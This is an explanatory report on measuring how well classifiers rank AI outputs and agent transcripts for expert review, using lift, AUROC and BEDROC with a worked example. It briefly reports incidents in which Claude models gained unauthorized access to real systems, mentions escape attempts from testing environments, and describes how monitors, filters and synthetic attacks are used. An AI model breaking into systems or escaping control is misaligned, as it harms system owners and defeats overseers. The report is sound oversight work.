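# Evaluating classifiers that select AI model outputs for expert review: hit rates, enrichment and early recognition

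## What does a triage classifier do, and what must its evaluation show?

A triage classifier is a model that scores the outputs of an AI system so that human experts can review the highest-scoring ones first. The outputs may be answers to users, pieces of code, or transcripts of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line). A small share of these outputs is harmful. For example, a user may have obtained help with a weapon, or an agent may have broken into a computer it had no permission to enter. The classifier ranks outputs for review but does not block them. The experts judge which outputs are harmful and decide what to do about them.

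Chemists searching for new drugs have long had to evaluate such rankings, because they rank large libraries of compounds by computer and can test only the top of the list in the laboratory. They developed several measures that also suit AI monitoring, including the enrichment factor and a family of scores for early recognition, which means placing the sought items near the top of the ranking. All of these measures are calculated from a few basic quantities.

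### Why experts cannot read everything

AI systems produce text far faster than people can read it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

A search that Anthropic ran later that summer gives an idea of how much reading this would involve. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes searching roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first automated stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work. The search found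 four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others of similar or worse severity.

Human attention is also scarce in more ordinary work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog in reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a developer trains a model by rewarding success. Automated checks flagged faulty environments and a person had to rule on each flag, but by spring 2026 the faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. More flags would not have helped, because staff already had more than they could handle.

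Summaries can partly reduce how much experts have to read. Anthropic describes a method on its Alignment Science Blog that summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes those summaries, so a reviewer can see patterns of use before opening any single exchange. This lets experts cover more in an hour, but someone still has to choose which exchanges to open first.

### From scores to a review list

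The pool is the set of outputs from which the classifier selects. Its prevalence, or base rate, is the share of those outputs that are harmful. The review budget is the number of outputs the experts can read in a period, and the review fraction is that number divided by the size of the pool.

The classifier scores every output in the pool. A program sorts the outputs from highest to lowest score, and the experts read from the top until they have used up the budget. The score at which they stop is the threshold, and the share of all traffic scoring above it is the flag rate. An operator can also fix the threshold in advance and send everything above it to review, but the number of flags then varies with the traffic. In a bad week, experts who have time for 500 flags may receive 2,000, and they then need a second rule for choosing which to read.

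The review list depends only on the order of the scores. A score need not be a probability, and an operator could double every score or take its logarithm without changing what the experts read. Ties matter because they leave part of the order undecided. If a language model grades outputs from 1 to 10 and gives 2,000 of them a 10, a budget of 500 reviews covers only a quarter of those outputs, and chance or some arbitrary rule determines which ones.

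Choosing the pool of outputs matters as much as scoring them, because a classifier cannot rank outputs it never receives. Anthropic's initial scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three. Anthropic later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, which a better ranking of the original 141,000 could not have found.

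### Triage and blocking

Many safety classifiers block rather than triage. A blocking classifier examines a request or an action before it takes effect and refuses it if the score is too high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the two jobs separately in its appendix on internal monitoring, with one part on asynchronous monitoring, which examines activity after it happens, and another on blocking interventions.

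Triage and blocking differ mainly in whom a mistake affects. When a blocking classifier raises a false alarm, a user with a legitimate request gets a refusal, or an agent halts in the middle of useful work. A false alarm in triage takes a few minutes of an expert's time, and the user never learns of it. An operator can therefore accept a triage list on which most entries are harmless, but a blocking system would be unusable in most products if most of what it blocked were harmless. Anthropic's blocking monitor for its own agents, which checks every action first, suggests how rarely such a system has to intervene. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in the month, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

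Misses also have different consequences. When a blocking classifier misses harm, the harm goes ahead. In triage, the output already exists and the action has often already happened, so review can at most discover the harm early enough to contain it or prevent the next case. But a triage system can take longer, so it can pass an output through several models before anyone reads it, whereas a monitor that holds up every action must answer within seconds.

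Some systems both intervene automatically and alert a person. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its testing environments that detects escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm interrupts a test and takes up a person's time.

### A running example

The figures in this example are invented. The pool has 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, so the prevalence is 0.1%. The experts can read 500 outputs, a review fraction of 0.5%. Two classifiers, A and B, rank the same pool.

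| Position in the ranking | Harmful outputs, classifier A | Harmful outputs, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 60 | 30 |
| 501 to 5,000 | 10 | 65 |
| 5,001 to 100,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 100 |

The example assumes that harmful outputs are evenly spaced within each band and that experts recognize every harmful output they read. If the experts had time to read only 250 outputs, they would find 30 harmful ones with A and 15 with B.

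Classifier A is better at the very top of the ranking, but B is better over the first 5,000 places, where it finds 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and A finds 70. Most disagreements about how to evaluate triage concern how much weight to give each result.

Once the experts have a cut-off, every output falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a harmful output on the review list, and a false positive is a harmless output on the list. A false negative is a harmful output that stays off the list, and a true negative is a harmless one that stays off it. Two rates follow:

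- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of all harmful outputs that the classifier selects: true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless outputs that it selects: false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives.

With a cut-off at 500, the example gives these values.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
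|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 30 |
| False positives | 440 | 470 |
| False negatives | 40 | 70 |
| True negatives | 99,460 | 99,430 |
| Recall | 60% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 0.44% | 0.47% |

A has twice the recall of B, but their false-positive rates are almost the same because the review budget is so small. Even if all 500 reviews went to harmless outputs, the false-positive rate would be only 0.50% (500 of 99,900). A low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a triage classifier works well, since any classifier that selects so few outputs will have one.

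Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the cut-off. An evaluator can draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by moving the cut-off from the top of the ranking to the bottom and plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each step. The curve starts at zero on both axes, where the experts read nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where they read the whole pool. Random scores produce the diagonal between those two points, and a useful classifier produces a curve above it.

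The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example each curve consists of three straight segments, one per band, so the area is a sum of three strips, each with its width on the false-positive axis multiplied by its average recall. For A this comes to

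0.0044 × 0.30 + 0.0449 × 0.65 + 0.9507 × 0.85 ≈ 0.84,

and for B the same sum gives about 0.96. By this measure B is clearly better, although A finds twice as much harm in the 500 outputs that the experts will actually read, because the AUROC weighs the whole ranking equally.

### A pipeline in use

Anthropic runs a triage system over the work of its own agents. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the system in April, and the August report covers it in more detail. AI monitors examine records of agent activity after the fact and flag the suspicious ones, another automated stage filters out false positives, and people review the rest.

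That remainder is small, about 50 trajectories a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity standpoint. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a task, and researchers review these 50 by hand. Mint reports the same number in its coverage of a later Anthropic document, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to Mint, Anthropic says the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the highest priority to humans. Both accounts are secondhand, but they give the same figure and draw on different Anthropic publications.

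On these numbers, a person reviews about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. If both figures refer to the same traffic, the system analyses between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and a person reviews between one in two million and one in a million of them. The invented example has a much higher review rate, at one in 200 outputs.

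Neither ai.rud.is nor Business Today reports how many of those 50 transcripts reviewers confirmed as harmful. Without that count, the figure shows the reviewers' weekly workload but not how well the classifier selects transcripts, since 50 drawn at random would create the same workload.

### What an evaluation has to answer

The hit rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the expert confirms as harmful. In the example, it is 12% for classifier A (60 of 500) and 6% for B (30 of 500). It is the easiest of the quantities to obtain because the expert reviews already provide the data. Whether 12% is good depends on how common harm is in the pool (its prevalence), so evaluators also report lift, the hit rate divided by the prevalence.

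How much harm goes unread is much harder to establish. In the example, 40 harmful outputs go unread with A and 70 with B, but we know this only because the example specifies where the harmful outputs lie. In a real pool, experts haven't judged the outputs below the cut-off, so false negatives can't be told apart from true negatives. A pipeline with several stages adds another difficulty, since a later filter can discard what an earlier one caught. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful transcripts and the second keeps 80% of those (invented figures again), only 72% reach a reader. That final percentage is the one that matters for triage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach human review.

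The value of an evaluation also depends on how closely the test resembles deployment. According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI both assess their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. Synthetic attacks make up for the shortage of real cases, and the tester knows in advance which transcripts are harmful. But recall measured on them applies to real attacks only to the extent that the classifier responds to both in the same way, and real harm may be subtler or of a kind that nobody thought to construct. The harmless transcripts in the test should also resemble those in deployment, because harmless outputs compete with harmful ones for the same 500 review places. A classifier that easily separates attacks from short, routine transcripts may do much worse against the long, messy ones common in deployment.

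## What is a hit rate, and what does "better than chance" mean?

The phrase "hit rate" has two established meanings. Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals use it for the share of real signals that a person notices, and weather forecasters use it for the share of storms that they forecast. Both are recall, which is 60% for classifier A in the running example. Drug chemists usually mean the share of tested compounds that work, and by that definition A's hit rate is 12%. This report uses the chemists' meaning from here on.

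Even chemists use "hit rate" in different ways. *ShEPhERD-score* (Somers, Abeywardane and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that compares the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, uses the term for the enrichment a method achieves as a share of the highest enrichment possible. A reported hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

### Chance as a random draw

The baseline for "better than chance" is what the experts would find if they reviewed the same number of outputs drawn at random from the same pool. In the example, experts reviewing 500 random outputs would find 500 × 0.1% = 0.5 harmful ones on average.

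A single draw can of course do better or worse than its average. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k harmful outputs when experts draw 500 from the pool without replacement:

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(99,900, 500 − k) / C(100,000, 500),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When harm is rare and the draw is a small part of the pool, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same values with less work. With an average of 0.5, it is P(k) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k / k!. Random reviewers would find nothing about 61% of the time, one harmful output 30% of the time and two 7.6% of the time. They would find three or more only about 1.4% of the time.

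So a classifier that finds three harmful outputs in 500 reviews has beaten chance by the usual statistical standard, although it misses 97 of the 100 harmful outputs. A and B, which find 60 and 30, both pass easily, so the test doesn't help in choosing between them. A classifier that is better than chance can also fail the test. One that doubles the random rate would find one harmful output on average, but about 37% of the time it would find none.

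The advantage a classifier needs to beat chance convincingly also depends on how common harmful outputs are in the pool. If half of the 100,000 outputs were harmful, 500 random reviews would find 250 on average, and 269 or more only about 5% of the time. A classifier could then beat chance convincingly with a hit rate of about 54%, which is 8% higher than the 50% baseline in relative terms.

### Lift

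Lift measures the size of the advantage over chance. It is the hit rate divided by the prevalence, which gives 12% / 0.1% = 120 for A and 6% / 0.1% = 60 for B.

Recall leads to the same number. A random draw of 0.5% of the pool finds, on average, 0.5% of the harmful outputs, so an evaluator can also compare a classifier with chance by dividing its recall by the review fraction. For A this is 0.60 / 0.005 = 120, and for B it is 0.30 / 0.005 = 60. To see why the two forms must agree, let f be the number of harmful outputs found, n the number reviewed, H the number of harmful outputs in the pool and N the size of the pool. Then

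hit rate / prevalence = (f / n) / (H / N) = fN / nH,

recall / review fraction = (f / H) / (n / N) = fN / nH.

Chemists call this quantity the enrichment factor, and both forms appear in their papers. *AANet* (2025) divides the hit rate by the prevalence, while *DrugCLIP* (2023) divides the share of active compounds found by the share of the library selected. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) plots recall against the fraction tested, and dividing recall by that fraction at any point on the curve gives the enrichment factor there. The hit-rate form needs expert verdicts on the review list and an estimate of prevalence, and any error in that estimate affects the result. The recall form instead needs a representative set of outputs already known to be harmful.

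Lift also depends on which pool the random draw comes from, which is easy to get wrong in a pipeline with several stages. Suppose an operator uses B to cut the pool to its top 5,000 outputs, 95 of them harmful, and a second model then picks 500 of those for review, 60 of them harmful. Measured against the 5,000 outputs it received, the second model has a lift of 12% / 1.9% ≈ 6.3. Measured against the original pool, the pipeline has a lift of 120. Both figures are correct, because B's own lift at 5,000 is 19 and 19 × 6.3 ≈ 120. Reporting only the 6.3 understates the pipeline's lift, while attributing the whole 120 to the second model credits it with B's contribution.

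### Why lifts from different tests cannot be compared

Lift cannot exceed 1 / prevalence, because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%. It also cannot exceed 1 / review fraction, because recall cannot exceed 100%. The smaller limit applies. In the example, the limits are 1,000 and 200, so the maximum lift is 200, which a perfect classifier would reach by filling 100 of the 500 review places with all 100 harmful outputs.

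In a test set where half of the outputs are harmful, lift cannot exceed 2. Suppose an evaluator runs A and B on such a set with the thresholds from the example, and each selects the same shares of harmful and harmless outputs as before. A selects 60% of the harmful outputs and 0.44% of the harmless ones, so its hit rate is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.0044) = 99.3% and its lift is 1.99. B's hit rate is 98.5% and its lift is 1.97. The two classifiers score almost the same on this test, even though A finds twice as many harmful outputs as B in deployment.

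*The power metric* (Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in simulated lists of compounds. The simulations drew each active compound's position from an exponential distribution, with a parameter that sets how strongly the active compounds cluster near the top, and each simulation was repeated 10,000 times. With that parameter fixed at 20, average enrichment in the top 1% fell from 17.2 to 13.9 to 5.0 as the share of active compounds rose from 1% to 5% to 20%, and 5.0 is the highest value possible when 20% of the compounds are active.

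The review budget matters in the same way. If the experts in the example could read 5,000 outputs, the ceiling would be 20, and A would have a lift of 14 and B a lift of 19. A lift of 19 is nearly perfect with that budget, but with a budget of 500 it would be less than a tenth of the ceiling.

A benchmark can be useless for its purpose if the highest enrichment it allows is too low. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha, 2024) estimates that computer screening needs an enrichment of around 1,000 to produce results similar to mass laboratory testing. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark, has on average 61 decoys (compounds presumed inactive) for each active compound, so no method can reach an enrichment much above 60 on it.

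Comparisons within one test are much safer. Somers and colleagues used test libraries with enrichment ceilings from 29.4 to 79.8, and they warn that averaging raw enrichment across libraries mixes the quality of a method with the composition of the library. But dividing each value by its ceiling hardly changed the order of the 28 methods (a rank correlation of 0.996), because every method was tested on the same libraries.

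### Proposed repairs

Chemists have proposed several measures to replace lift or to estimate it better. The relative enrichment factor divides the number of actives found by the largest number that could be found with the same budget. In the example, that is 60 of 100 for A and 30 of 100 for B. Somers and colleagues call this quantity the hit rate. It removes the ceiling, but its meaning changes with the budget. It equals recall when the budget exceeds the number of harmful outputs, and the hit rate in this report's sense when the budget is smaller. As a result, in a simulation by Lopes and colleagues with 250 actives among 10,000 compounds, the measure fell from 42% for the top 0.5% of the list to 36% for the top 2.5%, where the number selected equals the number of actives, and then rose to 85% for the top 10%. The measure also doesn't show how a classifier compares with chance. A random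 draw scores 0.5% in the running example but 50% in a half-harmful pool of the same size.

*Regression Enrichment Surfaces* (Clyde, Duan and Stevens, 2020) uses a similar normalization for cases where activity is a matter of degree. It varies both the number of compounds selected and the threshold above which a compound counts as active, and plots the result as a surface. In its example, four models had similar summary scores. Three ranked all of the best drugs in their top 10%. The fourth did not, but it was the best choice when only one compound in 1,000 could go forward. A and B differ in the same way, and no single cut-off would show the difference. The drawback is that the method produces a chart instead of a single number.

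ROC enrichment divides recall by the false-positive rate. Recall is calculated only from harmful outputs and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so their ratio at a given threshold does not depend on how common harmful outputs are. Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Molecular machine learning with conformer ensembles*, recommend reporting it at fixed false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, because ordinary enrichment depends on the ratio of hits to misses in the dataset. But a review team has a fixed number of reviews, which may not correspond to any of these rates. ROC enrichment is also undefined when the selection contains no false positives, which happened in one of the simulations by Lopes and colleagues.

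In small tests, ROC enrichment can depend on very few cases. Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli tested models on 1,086 compounds, of which 22 inhibited the virus that causes COVID-19. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, their best model had a ROC enrichment of 16.1, compared with 0.4 for a standard model. An enrichment of 16.1 at that rate means a recall of about 8%, or fewer than two of the 22 inhibitors. They acknowledge that the result may be partly luck.

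The power metric is recall divided by the sum of recall and the false-positive rate. Lopes and colleagues developed it from an older measure, Youden's index, which subtracts the false-positive rate from recall. In their example, two methods search 10,000 compounds for 100 active ones. The first selects 4,050 compounds and finds 90 actives, and the second selects 150 and finds 51. Youden's index is 0.5 for both, but the power metric is 0.69 for the first method and 0.98 for the second.

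In their simulations, the power metric changed little with the cut-off or the share of actives. As that share rose from 1% to 20%, enrichment fell from 17.2 to 5.0, but the power metric only moved from 0.95 to 1.00. The drawback is that good classifiers all score close to 1. With 100 actives in 10,000 compounds, doubling the simulation's quality parameter from 20 to 40 raised enrichment in the top 1% from 17 to 31, but the power metric only rose from 0.95 to 0.98. This happens because the power metric is the hit rate a classifier would have in a pool where half the outputs are harmful, and even a mediocre classifier does well in such a pool. The power metric is also ROC enrichment on a compressed scale, because a ROC enrichment of R always gives a power metric of R / (R + 1).

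Here are the measures for the running example, with the cut-off at 500 reviews:

| | Random draw | Classifier B | Classifier A | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| Relative enrichment factor | 0.5% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| ROC enrichment | 1 | 64 | 136 | 250 |
| Power metric | 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

A ranks ahead of B on all four measures. An operator choosing between classifiers on one pool needs only the lift at the real budget, which is easier to explain than the alternatives.

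The Bayes enrichment factor of Brocidiacono and colleagues is another way to estimate lift. It uses the recall form, dividing the share of known actives that score above a cut-off by the share of randomly chosen compounds that do. The evaluator doesn't need to establish which of the random compounds are inactive. For triage, an evaluator could score 10,000 random outputs from deployment and use the 50th-highest score as the cut-off, which corresponds to a review fraction of 0.5%. If 120 of 200 known harmful outputs score above it, the estimated lift is 0.60 / 0.005 = 120. The random sample probably contains about ten harmful outputs, but this doesn't bias the comparison, since a real review list would contain such outputs too.

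The ceiling is then 1 / review fraction, whatever the mix in the test. On DUD-E, Brocidiacono and colleagues found that the usual formula and theirs nearly agreed for the top 1% of compounds, where the strongest scoring method had median enrichments of 21 and 23, respectively. For the top 0.1%, the medians were 42 and 77, because the benchmark's ceiling limited the usual formula.

The new estimate becomes noisy when the review fraction is small. In the triage example, only 50 random outputs lie above the cut-off, and at a review fraction of 0.05% there would be five. Brocidiacono and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals are wide and that the estimate is statistically biased because it is a ratio of two estimated quantities. A better formula also can't make up for unrepresentative test cases. AutoDock Vina, a common screening program, had a median Bayes enrichment of 7.7 for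 the top 1% on DUD-E, but only 1.5 and 1.3 on the two halves of a new benchmark with weaker active compounds and a random sample drawn from the same chemical source. In triage, synthetic attacks used as test cases may be unrepresentative too.

### What an average lift hides

Somers and colleagues tested 28 methods on 43 proteins and measured enrichment in the top 1% of the ranking for each of the 1,204 pairs of method and protein. The average across methods ranged from 1.6 for FGFR1 to 33.3 for CXCR4. Enrichment was below 1, the value expected from a random ranking, in 146 pairs (12%), and no method beat random on every protein. The method with the highest average, 18.6, reached 51.2 on one protein but found no active compounds in the top 1% for two others.

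Some of these failures may be bad luck. No library had more than 95 active compounds, so finding even one in the top 1% would give an enrichment above 1. A result below random therefore means that the method found none there. A random ranking would also find none between about 39% and 79% of the time, depending on the library. The 146 pairs show how often a method with a good average finds no active compounds in the top 1% for a particular protein, but they do not show that 146 methods rank worse than chance.

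A classifier's lift can differ between categories of harm, just as it can between proteins in drug discovery. Suppose that 70 of the 100 harmful outputs in the example concern hacking and 30 concern weapons, and that the weapons outputs are the 30 that A ranks below position 5,000. All 60 harmful outputs that A puts on the review list therefore concern hacking. A's lift is (60 / 70) / 0.005 ≈ 171 for hacking and 0 for weapons. Its overall lift is still 120, because overall lift is the average of the category lifts weighted by the number of harmful outputs in each (0.7 × 171 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 120). The rarer a category is, the less a total failure on it lowers the overall lift, so an evaluator should report the lift and the number of harmful outputs for each category.

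## Which metrics reward finding harmful outputs early?

Lift is measured at a single cut-off, so a better order above or below that point does not change it. AUROC covers the whole ranking, but in the running example it is higher for B, the wrong classifier for a budget of 500 reviews. Chemists have proposed several measures that lie between these two.

### AUROC and the average rank

An evaluator can calculate AUROC from one number, the average rank of the harmful outputs. If a pool of N outputs contains H harmful ones and r̄ is their average rank, then

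AUROC = 1 − (r̄ − (H + 1) / 2) / (N − H).

The term (H + 1) / 2 is the average rank of the harmful outputs in a perfect ranking, where they fill the first H places. Subtracting it from r̄ leaves the average number of harmless outputs ranked above a harmful one. This is about 16,100 of the 99,900 harmless outputs for A and about 4,400 for B, which gives the values of 0.84 and 0.96.

The lowest-ranked harmful outputs contribute most to such an average. A's 30 harmful outputs below position 5,000 account for 97% of its sum of ranks. If those 30 moved up to an average position of 10,000, A's AUROC would rise to 0.97 and overtake B's, but the experts would still review the same 500 outputs. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) write in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* that in drug screening, too, late finds quickly cancel out the credit for early ones.

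Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, derived formulas linking AUROC to the average rank and to the area under the accumulation curve, which plots recall against the share of the list tested. They concluded that all three are poor measures of early recognition, for the same reasons. Three invented rankings of the example pool have the same AUROC:

| Where the 100 harmful outputs lie | AUROC | Found in 500 reviews |
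|---|---|---|
| 50 in the first 50 places, 50 in the last 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Spread evenly through the pool | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| All in the middle | 0.5 | 0 |

A random ranking also scores 0.5 on average. But a review team would want a classifier that puts half of the harmful outputs in the first 50 places, because its lift at the experts' budget is 100.

### Robust initial enhancement and BEDROC

Sheridan and colleagues proposed robust initial enhancement (RIE) in 2001. It replaces the hard cut-off with a weight that shrinks steadily down the list. An output at position r gets the weight e^(−αr/N), where α sets how steeply the weights fall. The evaluator averages the weights of the harmful outputs and divides by the average weight of all positions in the pool:

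RIE = [(1/H) × Σ e^(−αrᵢ/N)] / [(1/N) × (1 − e^(−α)) / (e^(α/N) − 1)],

where rᵢ is the rank of the i-th harmful output and the sum runs over all H of them. A random ranking scores 1 on average, as it does with lift. The documentation of a chemistry software library, scikit-fingerprints' *rie_score*, describes RIE as a remedy for the high variance of the enrichment factor when there are few active compounds. An output that slips from position 500 to 501 drops out of the count behind lift altogether, but its weight in RIE hardly changes.

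The highest possible RIE depends on prevalence, which makes raw values hard to interpret. Truchon and Bayly therefore rescaled it to run from 0, when every harmful output is at the bottom, to 1, when they are all at the top. They called the result the Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, or BEDROC:

BEDROC = (RIE − RIEmin) / (RIEmax − RIEmin).

The two limits are

RIEmax = (N/H) × (1 − e^(−αH/N)) / (1 − e^(−α)),

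RIEmin = (N/H) × (1 − e^(αH/N)) / (1 − e^α).

For a given pool and α, BEDROC contains the same information as RIE, and Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of exactly 1 between them.

Here is the calculation for the running example with α = 20, the default in scikit-fingerprints' *bedroc_score*. The average weight is 0.952 in positions 1 to 500, 0.597 in positions 501 to 5,000 and 0.019 below that. A's harmful outputs therefore have an average weight of

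0.60 × 0.952 + 0.10 × 0.597 + 0.30 × 0.019 ≈ 0.636,

and B's have an average weight of

0.30 × 0.952 + 0.65 × 0.597 + 0.05 × 0.019 ≈ 0.674.

The average over the whole pool is 0.05, so RIE is 12.7 for A and 13.5 for B. RIEmax is 19.8 and RIEmin is practically zero, so BEDROC, which is designed to reward early recognition, is still higher for B (0.68) than for A (0.64).

### Choosing α

B leads because α = 20 spreads the weight over far more outputs than the experts can read. The share of the weight on the top fraction z of the list is (1 − e^(−αz)) / (1 − e^(−α)). With α = 20, the top 8% has 80% of the weight, but the top 0.5%, which the experts read, has less than 10%. Putting 80% of the weight on the top fraction z requires an α of about 1.61 / z, which is 322 for the top 0.5%. The scikit-fingerprints documentation gives a looser rule, that α is roughly 1 divided by the fraction of interest.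 Here that would be 200, which puts 63% of the weight on the outputs the experts read.

| α | Weight on the top 500 | BEDROC, classifier A | BEDROC, classifier B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 322 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.004 |

A scores higher than B once α exceeds about 26, so an evaluator who kept the default of 20 would choose B, and one who picked 30 would choose A. The scores also fall as α rises, although the order of outputs in each ranking stays the same. At α = 322, a perfect score requires the 100 harmful outputs to fill the first 100 places, but A's 60 highest-ranked harmful outputs are spread over the first 500.

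The review *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies* explains that BEDROC can be read as the probability that an active compound ranks ahead of a hypothetical competitor whose position follows an exponential distribution with parameter α. The competitor usually ranks near the top, so a random ranking scores about 1/α, much less than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC.

This reading holds only if α times the prevalence is small. In the example, the product is 0.02 at α = 20, and A's BEDROC of 0.643 is close to the true probability of 0.636. At α = 322, the product is 0.32, and the BEDROC of 0.35 is above the true probability of 0.30. In a pool where half the outputs are harmful, the product at α = 20 is 10, and a random ranking has a BEDROC of 0.5. A reader who assumed that the chance value was 1/α, or 0.05, would mistake the random ranking for an excellent one.

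An evaluator can also rescale BEDROC so that a random ranking scores 0, by subtracting the chance value and dividing by 1 minus the chance value. At α = 20, this would lower A's score in this pool only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.62. In the half-harmful pool, it would lower a score of 0.5 to 0, so evaluators should state which version they use.

### Objections to BEDROC

Many critics object to BEDROC's dependence on α. *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening* (Empereur-mot, Guillemain and colleagues, 2015) argues that BEDROC's sensitivity to this parameter makes it difficult to compare evaluations without bias. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver) adds that BEDROC is not tied to any particular number of tests, because even compounds found very late keep some weight.

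Their example concerns PPARg, a protein linked to obesity and diabetes, with 85 active compounds in a list of about 3,200. At α = 20, a consensus of two screening programs scored 0.743, while one of those programs, Surflex-dock, scored 0.687. Yet the top 1% of the consensus ranking, 32 compounds, contained one fewer active compound than Surflex-dock's top 1%. The consensus scored higher because it had five more active compounds in roughly the top 10%, which has 86% of the weight at α = 20, while the top 1% has only 18%. Chemists usually test much less than 10% of a list, and even at that depth the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

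Setting α from the review budget before looking at any scores answers much of this objection, because it prevents picking an α that favours one classifier and puts most of the weight on outputs that experts will read. Scores from different pools still aren't comparable. The drug-repurposing review advises against comparing BEDROC across values of α. It also reports Jain's objection that the total numbers of positives and negatives in the test can inflate BEDROC and similar measures.

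Researchers also disagree about what BEDROC score counts as good. Zhao and colleagues say Truchon and Bayly imply that a ranking must score at least 0.5 to be useful, and they consider this far too strict. They simulated a million random rankings of 1,000 compounds, ten of them active, at α = 20. Only 1% scored above 0.22, and the highest score was 0.354. A classifier could therefore be clearly better than chance and still score below 0.5. But according to the drug-repurposing review, Truchon and Bayly meant BEDROC to measure how useful a ranking is for screening, not how much it improves on a random order. The two thresholds therefore measure different things, since a triage classifier can beat chance without being worth deploying.

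The chance threshold also depends on how many active compounds the list contains. In the same simulations, the score that a random ranking exceeds 5% of the time fell from 0.20 with five active compounds to 0.14 with 20, then rose to 0.17 with 100. More active compounds make a random score less variable, which lowers the threshold. But with 100, α times prevalence is 2 and the average random score has risen to about 0.12, which pushes the threshold back up.

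Zhao and colleagues found a more basic drawback, which they call the "seesaw effect". When a measure puts more weight on the top of the list, fewer active compounds influence it, and it becomes harder to tell a good ranking from a random one. In their simulations, AUROC detected real improvements most often and BEDROC at α = 20 least often. The effect would be stronger at α = 322, because the score would depend almost entirely on the top few percent of the list.

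Those simulations favor AUROC, however, because they drew the positions of active compounds from exponential distributions that differed only in steepness. A ranking that was better at the top was therefore better at every other depth too. Under that assumption, the positions of harmful outputs far down the list help show which classifier is better at the top. For A and B those positions are misleading, because A is better over the first 500 places and B over the first 5,000, and with more data AUROC would rank B higher more reliably.

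The enrichment factor ignores the order of outputs on either side of the cut-off. Truchon and Bayly made this criticism in 2007, and *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening* gives it as the reason for reporting BEDROC alongside enrichment in the top 1%. Suppose one classifier ranks 60 harmful outputs in places 1 to 60, another ranks 60 in places 441 to 500, and both rank the other 40 far down the list. Both have a lift of 120 at 500 reviews, but at α = 322 their BEDROC scores are 0.64 and 0.15. If the experts always review all 500, the difference affects only how soon they find the harmful outputs, but if they stop after 250, they find 60 with the first classifier and none with the second.

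It is less clear how often the choice between AUROC and BEDROC matters. Empereur-mot and colleagues cite earlier work that found AUROC, BEDROC and the average rank to be closely related. *Do BEDROC results correlate with AUC* (2016), a cheminformatics blog post, reports only a moderate correlation, about 0.7, between how the two metrics rank methods, so they can still rank individual methods quite differently.

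### Partial AUROC and fixed false-positive rates

Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate gives the average recall over that range. With a limit of 0.5%, A scores 0.34 and B 0.16, but with a limit of 10%, A scores 0.66 and B 0.77. The limit therefore has the same effect as α, and the evaluator has to choose it with the review budget in mind.

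Ash and Hughes-Oliver accept that partial AUROC is a step towards early recognition, but object that it still doesn't account for how rare active compounds are. Empereur-mot and colleagues add that a ROC curve can be visually misleading, because equal distances on its two axes represent very different numbers of compounds. In the running example, one percentage point is one output on the recall axis but 999 outputs on the false-positive axis.

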